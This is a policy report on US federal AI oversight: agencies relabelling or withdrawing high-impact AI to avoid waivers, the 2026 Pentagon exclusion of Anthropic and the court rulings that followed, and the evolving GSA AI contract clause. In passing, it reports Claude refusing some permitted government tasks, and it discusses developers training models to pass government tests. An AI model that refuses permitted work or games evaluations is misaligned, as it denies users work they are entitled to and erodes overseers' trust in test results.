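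| Veterans Affairs | Moved four systems back to pre-deployment or retired them; filled in the safeguard fields for 90 others | Withdrawal |
| State | Retired one pilot; listed no appeal process for its two other high-impact uses | Withdrawal; possibly unmet duties |
| NASA | Had not finished monitoring plans or an independent review for its one high-impact system | Unmet duties |
| Labor | Reported full compliance for its one high-impact system | None |

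Eight uses in this table stopped being subject to the rules through relabelling or withdrawal, and one received a waiver. These numbers are small. M-25-21 requires an agency to stop using a system that lacks the safeguards, but the EPA and NASA each had an unfinished system and reported no waiver for it. If they kept the systems running, they breached the memo, and FedScoop reported no penalty.

Some of the withdrawals may show that the rule worked as intended. If VA staff stopped using the four systems, patients were no longer exposed to tools that lacked the required safeguards. But a changed status in a spreadsheet does not prove that anyone stopped using a system, and FedScoop relied on what agencies posted and told it.

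The relabelling at Oak Ridge is also easy to defend. Copilot is a general office assistant, and someone who uses it to draft a memo is not making a decision about anyone's rights. The same product could be high-impact if staff used it to choose which applicants to reject. The label therefore depends on how people use the tool, and that use can change without anyone updating the inventory.

The Los Alamos waiver may have been unnecessary. The tool searches documents for lessons from past work, and the Energy Department listed it as not high-impact, so the safeguards did not apply. M-25-21's definition of an agency also excludes contractor-run government laboratories that do national defense research, and Los Alamos is one. The department may have chosen to follow the rules anyway, or it may have selected the wrong answer, since the inventory's question about independent review was multiple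 choice.

No later waiver is publicly known, but the public record has large gaps. The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories when FedScoop published its survey, and they did not answer FedScoop's questions. Justice and Homeland Security account for 169 of the government's 445 high-impact uses, or 38 percent. Homeland Security had been partially shut down for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that the shutdown did not excuse missing a deadline the department had known about for a year.

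### What the inventory shows

OMB combined the agencies' lists into one inventory, which it last updated on April 14, 2026, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The 445 high-impact uses make up 12 percent of the total, down from about 16 percent for the uses flagged in 2024. The VA has 215 of the 445.

The share of AI uses labelled high-impact varies widely between agencies. According to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of OMB's data, the VA applied the label to 215 of its 367 uses, while the Department of Health and Human Services applied it to 2 of 447. Some difference is reasonable, because the VA runs hospitals and much of the health department's work is research and administration. But it is hard to believe that only two AI uses at a department responsible for Medicare and drug approvals significantly affect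 anyone's health or benefits.

Agencies classified another 110 uses as "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", meaning that the uses were on the memo's list of risky purposes but an official decided they did not meet the definition. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision, a definition she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that the phrase might confuse some officials and give others a loophole. For example, a tool that ranks benefit claims for a human reviewer may shape most of the outcomes even if it is never the formal basis for a decision.

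However, the 2024 memo also told agencies to ask whether an AI output served as a "principal basis" for a decision. The main changes were in who could answer that question and how much evidence they needed.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories to see how often agencies changed the risky label. Agencies kept the label on 175 of the uses they had flagged in 2024 and dropped it from 32, or about 15 percent. Nine of those 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and some of the 32 helped FBI field offices sort threats. Agencies added the label to eight other uses. The study could not match systems whose names had changed, so the true number of dropped labels could be higher.

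The inventory contains little evidence that the safeguards are in place. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. In AI Analytics' tally, agencies reported a completed independent review for 37 of the 445 high-impact uses and a working appeal process for 16. They left about 71 percent of the safeguard answers blank.

The blanks are less serious than they look because agencies had to answer these questions only for fully deployed systems, and many high-impact uses are still being developed or piloted. An agency may also have done the work without recording it. Friedler noticed that the VA published more about its precautions in 2024 than in 2025, which may reflect a change in its reporting rather than in the precautions themselves.

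The only known waiver covers a tool outside the 445 high-impact uses, so known waiver exposure would be zero. This measure counts uses because the inventory gives no dollar values. But for most of the 445 uses, the public cannot tell whether the agency has tested the system.

### Were the duties bearable, or were other exits cheaper?

One explanation for the low number of waivers is that agencies found the duties manageable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024. An agency can extend an existing appeals process to cover AI, and it can test a model without access to its code by sending it questions. The VA, which had the most work to do, reported that it had complied for all 90 of its deployed high-impact systems. Agencies also kept the label on most of the systems they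 had flagged in 2024, which they probably would not have done if they had found the duties unmanageable.

Many safeguards in the agency inventories are still incomplete, which suggests that agencies have found the duties hard to meet. Staffing is one likely reason. Independent review requires someone who understands AI and did not work on the system, and the government has few such people. Brookings found only 160 federal job listings since the start of 2025 for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. In October 2026, an Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency in that position would seem to need a waiver from the human oversight requirement if its system is high-impact.

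The other explanation is that agencies had easier ways to avoid the rules. A waiver requires a risk assessment, a decision by a senior official, a report to OMB, a public justification and a new confirmation every year. Relabelling a system requires a written explanation, calling it a pilot requires a certificate, and leaving a field blank requires nothing. A chief AI officer who publishes a waiver also creates a record that journalists and courts can use if the system later harms someone.

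Easier alternatives to waivers probably explain more of the low number of waivers. In 2024, agencies could get more time by submitting a plan to OMB, and they did so for most of their flagged systems. The 2025 memo removed that option, but waivers did not replace it. The 2026 record shows relabelling, withdrawal and unfinished work, often at agencies that reported no waivers. The evidence is weaker on how much of this was evasion, because outsiders can rarely check whether an AI output is the principal basis for a decision. An audit of the 110 presumed uses would help to settle that.

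Both explanations concern agencies as users of AI. M-25-21 requires the VA to test a diagnostic tool before doctors rely on it, but does not directly require anything of the company that built the tool. When the VA's chief AI officer waives a test, the department excuses itself. Under an AI safety condition, an official would instead excuse a company, which might lobby for the waiver and whose competitors might object.

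An agency's main way to avoid the current duties is to describe its use of a model as minor. A developer's duty to test a model for dangerous abilities would not depend on how one agency uses it, unless the drafters tied the duty to high-impact uses. The record is therefore better evidence of how officials apply a flexible definition than of how often they would excuse a developer.

### New ways out since the deadline

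Guidance issued since the deadline has made it easier to avoid the safeguards. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) describes an August 2026 memo from the Office of Personnel Management. The office advised that AI probably does not need the extra safeguards if it supports the evaluation of applicants or checks quality before a job offer. Yet M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for pre-employment screening.

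The advice may be right for a tool that only checks whether an application is complete. It is more doubtful for a tool that scores candidates, because a manager with 500 applications may read only those with the highest scores. A single memo can influence how every agency labels its hiring tools, much as a class waiver would, but it does not increase the number of waivers.

In October, the Department of Homeland Security updated its AI directive to let its chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including the bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026), which reported that experts were alarmed. This power is broader than the OMB waiver, which covers only the minimum safeguards, one system at a time. A department directive cannot override OMB's memo, so the safeguards for high-impact systems should still apply. But OMB's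 publication rule covers only waivers of those safeguards, so the department might not have to tell the public if it waived one of its own bans.

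## What happens when defense agencies want AI that a restriction covers?

OMB's safeguards for high-impact AI do not apply to national security systems, so the civilian record is a poor guide to what the military would do if a rule covered an AI model it wanted. The closest case is from 2026, when President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. The order gave the department six months to stop, and about a week later the department's chief information officer wrote rules for exemptions beyond that deadline.

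The order was not an AI safety condition. In one respect it was the reverse, because the government acted against a developer that would not remove two of its own limits on how customers used its models. The case shows how an agency behaves when a restriction covers a model it values, but not whether officials would excuse a company from safety testing.

### The dispute over permitted uses

Before the dispute, the department had treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over the restriction. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that Claude was the first frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models) approved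 for classified government networks.

Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Defense Department asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required "any lawful use" wording in all of the department's contracts for AI services.

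In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the department said it would not let a company insert itself into the chain of command by restricting lawful uses of a critical capability. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later told the court that the company's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to their limits. A commander who has to call during an operation may get the answer too late.

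Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the two limits concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, but objects to the department's use of a law against sabotage to punish a company for its public statements and negotiating position.

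Each side had a point that the other did not really answer. A model may be unreliable at a lawful use, so a right to all lawful uses does not settle whether a use is safe. But the exception that Michael described was in effect a waiver clause under which a private company would grant the waivers, and a military would understandably reject that.

### Four orders in five days

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities." He then gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the department would label it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the label implies that the company is a danger to national security and using the Act implies that it is essential to national security.

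Anthropic refused, and four orders followed:

| Order | What it covered | Claimed basis | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's social media post, February 27 | All federal use of Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as Defense | Presidential direction | The California court found it retaliatory and ruled against most of the agencies that carried it out |
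| Hegseth's post, February 27 | Any commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic | None that the government later defended | The same court held it unlawful |
| Defense designation, March 3 | Purchases for the department's national security systems | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The same court held it unlawful |
| Defense exclusion, March 3 | Anthropic's place in the department's information technology supply chain | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

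The formal orders were much milder than Hegseth's post, according to Amodei's account in Breaking Defense (2026). They let a company that sells to the military keep using Claude for its other customers. Hegseth's post would have made such a company choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and the government later conceded that no statute allowed this.

Both statutes require the secretary to find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available." Hegseth made that finding and repeated it to Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*. Judge Lin of the Northern District of California found that the record for the § 3252 designation included the required sentence but no discussion of less intrusive measures. The notices to Congress also lacked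 that discussion, which § 3252 requires them to include.

To waive the defense limit on arbitration agreements, an official must also explain the alternatives. If nobody with the power to object reads the explanation, an official can meet such a requirement by copying the requirement's own wording.

### The phase-out and the exemption

Most civilian agencies that used Claude began cutting it off within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access at once, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended use of Claude on March 3. The Defense Department, where Claude was part of military systems, had six months to cut it off.

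Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, issued a memorandum with a 180-day deadline. She told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks, and to write the ban into current and future contracts with defense companies. The court dates the memorandum March 5, but Reuters saw one dated March 6, apparently the same document.

According to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), Davies's office would consider an exemption only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances," for mission-critical activities that directly support national security operations and have no viable alternative. A unit that wanted an exemption had to submit a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk.

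This exemption is a waiver based on both mission need and national security. On paper, it is stricter than most waiver clauses for older contract restrictions, including the DNI's power under Section 889. But the Pentagon would decide for itself whether an activity was critical and whether an alternative was viable, and Reuters did not report any time limit or duty to publish.

Units might also find it hard to meet the "no viable alternative" test honestly. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers. If he was right, few units should qualify. A unit that had built its work around Claude could still argue that no replacement would be ready in time, and that claim would be hard for anyone outside the unit to check.

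Nobody needed an exemption before the 180 days ran out in early September, and by then court orders had made the deadline's status uncertain. On March 26, the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* barred agencies from enforcing three of the four orders. The § 4713 exclusion was not part of that case and stayed in force because the appeals court hearing the other lawsuit declined on April 8 to suspend it. Judge Lin's August ruling reviews the government's record in detail and mentions no exemption, but she issued it a few days before the deadline, so the omission is weak evidence that the department never granted one.

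The 180-day phase-out may have mattered more than the exemption. A department that used Claude fully during that period and then stopped would have had about half of a normal year's use in the first year of the ban, and none of it would count toward waiver exposure. The delay was reasonable, since removing software from military systems overnight could endanger people who depend on it. But an AI safety condition with the same delay would leave an untested model in service for six months.

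### How use continued

The public evidence on military use of Claude varies in quality. In its April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the appeals court states that the department began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024. Court documents also describe a disagreement about one operation. Michael says an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's part in it while talking to a software supplier. Before the ban, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the government does not dispute this.

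The claim that the military was using Claude in Iran is less certain, because Reuters' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) attributes it to one unnamed source. If the source was right, the department was relying on the model in combat in the same week it declared Anthropic a risk.

Negotiations also continued after Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close here," two days after he had written the memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat. Judge Lin took the email as evidence that the stated reason was a pretext. Michael may simply have hoped that a signed contract would remove the risk he had described, although the government later argued that Anthropic could have tampered with its models whatever the contract allowed.

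In April, Anthropic announced a program that used its new model, Mythos, to find and fix weaknesses in important software. The company briefed senior officials at several agencies, and on April 17 Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. These contacts are undisputed in the court record. The judge also cited news reports that OMB was preparing rules to let agencies use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

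The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so if the reports are accurate, one part of the department started using a new model from a supplier within weeks of that supplier's exclusion. The agency may have relied on the phase-out period or an exemption, or it may have received the model without buying it, since Anthropic offered some of this help to national security customers at no cost. The government gave the court no explanation. It could have argued that relying on a model to search for software flaws is less dangerous than relying on one inside a weapons system, which would make the exclusion consistent with the agency's use of the model.

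Accounts differ on whether the department ended its contracts with Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, reports that the department canceled them after the designation. But the government argued in the California case that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts, and Judge Lin said this was because of her injunction.

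The department's conduct supports two predictions about AI safety conditions. It kept the model for months, created a way to keep it longer and went on negotiating with the supplier, so a defense agency would probably ask for time and exemptions if a safety condition covered a model it already used. Yet Hegseth was willing to exclude a model he had just praised, and his department gave up access to a valuable product, at least formally, over a principle its leaders cared about. They would be more likely to do the same over safety testing if they cared about it as much and the next supplier's model was good.

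### Why two courts disagreed

Judge Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused § 3252. That statute concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she did not consider a supplier a saboteur for openly insisting on a contract term.

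She also found that the department had misunderstood the technology. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. But the department and outside cloud companies already test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks before approving it, and the department decides whether to install it.

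A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion under § 4713 by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had ample support for its view of the risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The argument over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. On free speech, the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supports regulating AI.

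The disagreement comes partly from the statutes. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, so the department did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But the judges also read the events differently. Judge Lin saw the refused tasks as a minor problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and one that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix. The majority in Washington took such refusals as evidence that the model might fail the military.

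At the hearing in May, the judges in the majority also stressed AI's unpredictability. Judge Rao called the model "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true, but the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other such model. Opacity is therefore a good reason to test every developer's models, but it only weakly supports excluding one developer.

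The government's stronger argument is about control. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writes that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. The remaining question is whether the department needed a supply-chain exclusion to deal with that uncertainty, when it could have let the contract end and bought from another supplier. The government answered that ordinary purchasing powers would not keep Claude out of its contractors' work. Judge Lin replied that existing rules on subcontractors seem to offer ways to keep it out, and that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem.

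The D.C. ruling could matter for safety conditions because the court counted restrictions inside a model as part of the risk. If a condition requires developers to build in safeguards, for example against help with biological weapons, their models will refuse some requests, including a few from officials with good reasons to ask. At the CDC, Anthropic and its partners dealt with refusals by adapting the model's use to the agency's work, and nobody had to waive the safeguard for other customers. A developer might still worry that one agency would require a safeguard and another would treat it as a defect. That worry should be smaller if the government's own contract requires the safeguard, since the court was considering limits that Anthropic had chosen for itself.

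On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case when Morse wrote on November 20.

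For now, the Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The government has lost in court over the wider ban on federal use, but the California ruling does not require any agency to buy from Anthropic.

### National security systems and the "any lawful use" rule

A safety condition could cover more or less of the military's AI, depending on how it treats national security systems. These include information systems used for intelligence activities, to command forces, or as an integral part of a weapon. Section 3252 applies only to such systems. A contract condition that copied OMB's exception for them would not cover a model the military used for intelligence or targeting, where a failure could do the most harm.

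A condition that did cover these systems would have to fit with the "any lawful use" wording in Hegseth's strategy. A duty to test a model before delivery and report the results seems compatible with it, because the department could still use the model as it liked afterward. A developer's safety framework could conflict with it if the framework led the company to withhold a model or forbid certain uses. The wording comes from a secretary's memorandum, so a later secretary could drop it without asking Congress. But a contracting officer choosing between the memorandum and a safety term adopted only as agency policy will probably follow the secretary.

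## What ways out do current federal AI contract terms and proposals contain?

GSA's contract clause on large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind most chatbots, took effect on October 19, 2026. The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, can also apply to other agencies that buy AI through GSA's contracts. Few of them should need a waiver, because GSA narrowed the clause before adopting it and in some cases lets contracting officers decide whether to use it.

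The clause mainly protects government data. The first draft did not require developers to test models for dangerous abilities or to publish a safety framework, and no reported change has added either requirement. But the clause includes a few safety terms, and its three versions show how an AI contract term can become weaker before anyone has to waive it.

### Three versions of one clause

GSA released the first draft of its proposed AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). A week earlier, the president had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The draft gave the government a license to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and required that the AI not refuse a task because of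 the developer's discretionary policies. The June draft limited the license to the work described in the contract, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Those in which an LLM processes government data, unless it is incidental or part of a common commercial product | Those in which the government buys a product with an LLM as a material feature, and government data goes in or comes out |
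| Accurate answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure them | The contractor "must ensure" them | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must "maximize" use of American LLMs | Some limits remain, with relief for fully open models |
| Contractor's duty over its AI suppliers | Responsible for their compliance | "Due diligence" | "Best efforts" to vet them |
| Notice of weaker safety guardrails | Within seven days | Within seven days | Within seven days, if the change is material |
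| Government's right to suspend use | Until performance issues are resolved | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |

Some of the changes made the clause stricter. The June draft dropped the "commercial efforts" qualifier, so a contractor would have had to guarantee that its model followed the government's principles on truthfulness and neutrality. The October version restored a softer standard but gave the government a broader right to suspend the AI.

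The October clause also closed a potentially very large exception. The June draft exempted LLMs built into common commercial products, such as word processors. The October clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features, according to Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Many civil servants are likely to use AI through office software, so the June exception might have removed more use from the clause than any plausible number of waivers.

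The October clause does not cover AI that contractors use internally. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause is "self-deleting" in such cases, meaning that it has no effect even if it appears in the contract. It also has no effect if the product's LLM features are not required, not accessed by the government or not used to process government data.

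Suppose an agency hires a consulting firm to study fraud in a benefits program, and the firm's staff use an LLM on their own systems to decide which cases look suspicious. The agency receives only a written report. Although the model influenced the findings, the clause would normally drop out of the contract unless the contracting officer had specified that it covers such tools. This exception is reasonable for a clause about AI that the government buys, but an AI safety condition with the same exception would miss models that affect government decisions through contractors' work.

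### What companies asked for

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement represents companies that sell commercial products to the government. Most of the detailed requests in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) came from the complaint that most contractors do not build the LLMs they use. The coalition argued that these contractors can't see how the developer trained a model, and that the big developers don't negotiate their standard terms.

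GSA accepted several of its requests at least in part:

| What the coalition wanted | What the October clause does |
|---|---|
| Leave out AI that staff use to prepare professional work | Leaves out internal tools, unless the contracting officer says otherwise |
| Require only "commercially reasonable efforts" on truthfulness | Requires "reasonable efforts" |
| Limit the 72-hour notice of "any known non-adherence" to breaches that threaten government data | Requires notice of "material" violations |
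| Set a standard cap on the cost of removing a failed system | Caps it at 25 percent of the affected order |
| Leave out AI features in all commercial products | Covers document and productivity tools |

The match does not prove that the coalition caused the changes, since other companies made similar complaints and GSA may have reached some of the same conclusions on its own. However, a GSA spokesperson told Will that the revised clause reflected the agency's work with stakeholders.

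GSA did not grant all of the companies' requests. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to the military and other agencies, urged it to withdraw the proposal. Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it does not control, and argued that GSA had no independent authority to issue a governmentwide rule. PSC (2026), a trade association for government service contractors, asked for a phased start. GSA made the clause mandatory for new contracts three weeks after releasing it, but left existing contracts to the contracting officer's discretion.

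The June draft required a contractor to report every breach it knew about, including late paperwork, so contracting officers would have received many useless notices. The October text limits reporting to "material" breaches. That change may matter more than it seems to, because the contractor now makes the first judgment about whether a breach is serious. If it decides that a breach is immaterial, the government may never learn enough to disagree.

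### When softer wording replaces a waiver

The rule on truthful answers shows how softening a term in advance can serve the same purpose as a waiver. As the coalition pointed out, no LLM can guarantee accurate answers. If GSA had adopted the June wording, every contractor would have been in breach, and GSA would have had to waive the rule for all of them or ignore the breaches. Under the "reasonable efforts" wording, a contractor can comply even though its model still makes mistakes, so it needs no waiver.

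The softer wording was sensible in this case because the stricter duty was impossible to meet. It would be harder to defend for a duty to run a particular safety test before delivery. A developer either runs a test or doesn't, so "reasonable efforts" would mainly let the developer argue that it did enough without finishing the test.

Softening a rule affects more contractors than most waivers do, and for longer. A waiver of the June wording for one company would have left the duty in place for the others, while the softer clause benefits every contractor, including those that could have met the stricter version, and lasts until someone rewrites it. But GSA made these changes after publishing two drafts and holding a public listening session, whereas many waivers of older restrictions became known only through leaks, lawsuits or audits. Anyone can compare the March and June texts with the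 final one, though GSA does not plan to publish a line-by-line comparison.

Advocacy groups as well as companies wanted a weaker clause. Four groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), objected to the "unbiased AI principles", which told contractors to keep their models neutral and free of "ideological dogmas", because they feared political misuse. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of this language with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). She considered the requirement unworkable both technically and as a contract term.

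Vague wording also lets officials be strict. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT told Will that an administration with a political agenda could interpret "reasonable efforts" broadly to put pressure on a company. He thought the final text left less room for this than the drafts did. The same clause could therefore burden one contractor heavily and another hardly at all, depending on the officials in charge.

### Does the clause allow waivers?

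The last paragraph of the March draft worked much like a waiver, though it wasn't called one. When an agency placed an order under a GSA contract, it and the company could agree to revise four parts of the clause: intellectual property and data handling, privacy, data portability, and changes to the AI. The part on changes to the AI covered notice of weakened guardrails and required contractors to make a reasonable effort to give the agency at least 30 days to evaluate a major new model before the old one became unavailable.

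An agency in a hurry could thus have agreed with the company to give up two of the draft's most useful safety terms, without giving a reason or telling anyone outside the contract. It could not have used that paragraph to give up the rights to test and suspend the AI, because the parties could not revise the part of the clause that contained them.

The June draft gave the contracting officer a similar power over data. Its data-handling rules applied "Unless otherwise expressly authorized by the Contracting Officer", according to text quoted by the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement. These rules included limits on who could read government data and a duty to delete it when the contract ended. An officer who used this power for one contract would be granting a waiver, though the draft did not use that word.

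The table compares these powers with the discretion that GSA's procurement rules give officials over the October clause.

| Text and status | What an official can set aside | Who decides | Test and time limit | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March draft (replaced) | Four parts of the clause, for one order | The agency and the company together | No test; lasts as long as the order | None required |
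| June draft (replaced) | Data-handling rules, for one contract | The contracting officer | None in that provision | None in that provision |
| October clause (in force), existing contracts | The whole clause, by not adding it | The contracting officer | Officer's discretion; no limit | None in GSA's general instructions |
| October clause (in force), all contracts | The whole clause, by rescinding it | GSA | No test in GSA's general instructions | None in GSA's general instructions |

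The October clause may also contain an express waiver power. Will's account mentions none, but a news article could easily leave out a few words like those in the June draft. Either way, a contracting officer doesn't need a waiver to keep the clause out of an existing contract.

### The safety duties leave much to discretion

The notice of weakened guardrails comes closest in the clause to an incident report about the model itself. For example, if a developer updates an LLM and then finds that the new version is much more willing to help plan a cyberattack, the contractor must tell the government within seven days. The earlier drafts required the notice to explain the purpose of the change, how the company had evaluated it and what new limitations it had found.

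However, the government learns of the problem only if someone finds it. Under the drafts, the seven-day period began when the contractor identified the change, and the clause is not known to require anyone to look for one. A company that resells another developer's model may know only what it reads in the developer's release notes. The coalition wanted GSA to limit the duty to changes that the contractor knew about or could reasonably discover from the developer. That would be fair to a reseller, but it would not help the agency much if the developer did not disclose the change.

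The clause also lets the government run automated tests of an LLM for safety, bias, truthfulness and any other factor it chooses. The March draft required the contractor to provide the tools for these tests and let the government keep its questions secret so that developers could not train their models to pass. This could be a strong safeguard, because the government would not have to rely on a developer's own results.

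Agencies have the right to test models but do not have to use it. An agency that needs a model urgently can skip the tests without seeking a waiver, and one that runs them can keep using a model that does badly. The March draft set no minimum score, and the October clause is not known to have added one. The public therefore could not tell from a lack of waivers under this clause how many models the government had tested.

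Both drafts also required contractors to hand over documents when the government asks, but only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures". A developer that never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons would have no results to provide and would not have to create any. The June draft also protected source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring.

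### Duties that follow the data

The clause makes contractors pass some duties down to their subcontractors. The June draft assigned duties by role, so a developer could have had duties even if another company hosted its model for the government. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) warned in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the draft would reach companies that were not parties to the main contract.

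Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes models, objected that someone who releases a model for anyone to download may have no relationship with the government and never see its data. Bruce Andrews, the company's chief external affairs officer, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA largely adopted that principle in its October clause, under which contractors pass duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

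The principle makes sense for data protection, since a company cannot leak files it never had, but it would work badly for safety testing. A model's dangerous abilities come mainly from how its developer trained it, and the company that hosts it may not be able to examine or change that training. A safety condition that followed the data could leave out the developer, which can address the problem, and bind a hosting company that can do little about it.

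The clause also does not require contractors to pass its foreign-control requirements down to developers of fully open models, who publish their training data and code as well as the weights. This exemption does not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but not the data and code. The distinction is reasonable, because outsiders can inspect a fully open model more thoroughly for hidden changes.

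The White House's planned security reviews have a broader exemption. According to a New York Times report that Will cites, officials said in August that the government would review only closed models for security risks, though this could change as the technology advances. If a contract condition had the same exemption, an agency could avoid a review by choosing an open model, and no official would have to approve a waiver.

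More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a July letter urging the government to protect open-weight models. They argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. This is a good reason to test closed models, but it does not show that open ones need less testing. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall every copy if someone later finds a dangerous ability.

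### A clause that depends on a memo

GSA's June request for comments, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether the agency would issue the clause through formal rulemaking, a class deviation or both. GSA chose to start with a deviation. Formal rulemaking is supposed to follow, with another comment period, but GSA had not announced dates when it released the clause.

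*GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) keeps each of GSA's deviations in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the permanent regulation. By contrast, a deviation described by the Department of Defense (2024), which adjusts the auditing and subcontract terms for commercial purchases, lasts three years unless the department rescinds it earlier. GSA's deviations will not lapse if no one renews them, but GSA can withdraw them at any time with another memo, and nothing forces the agency to reconsider or defend them by a fixed date.

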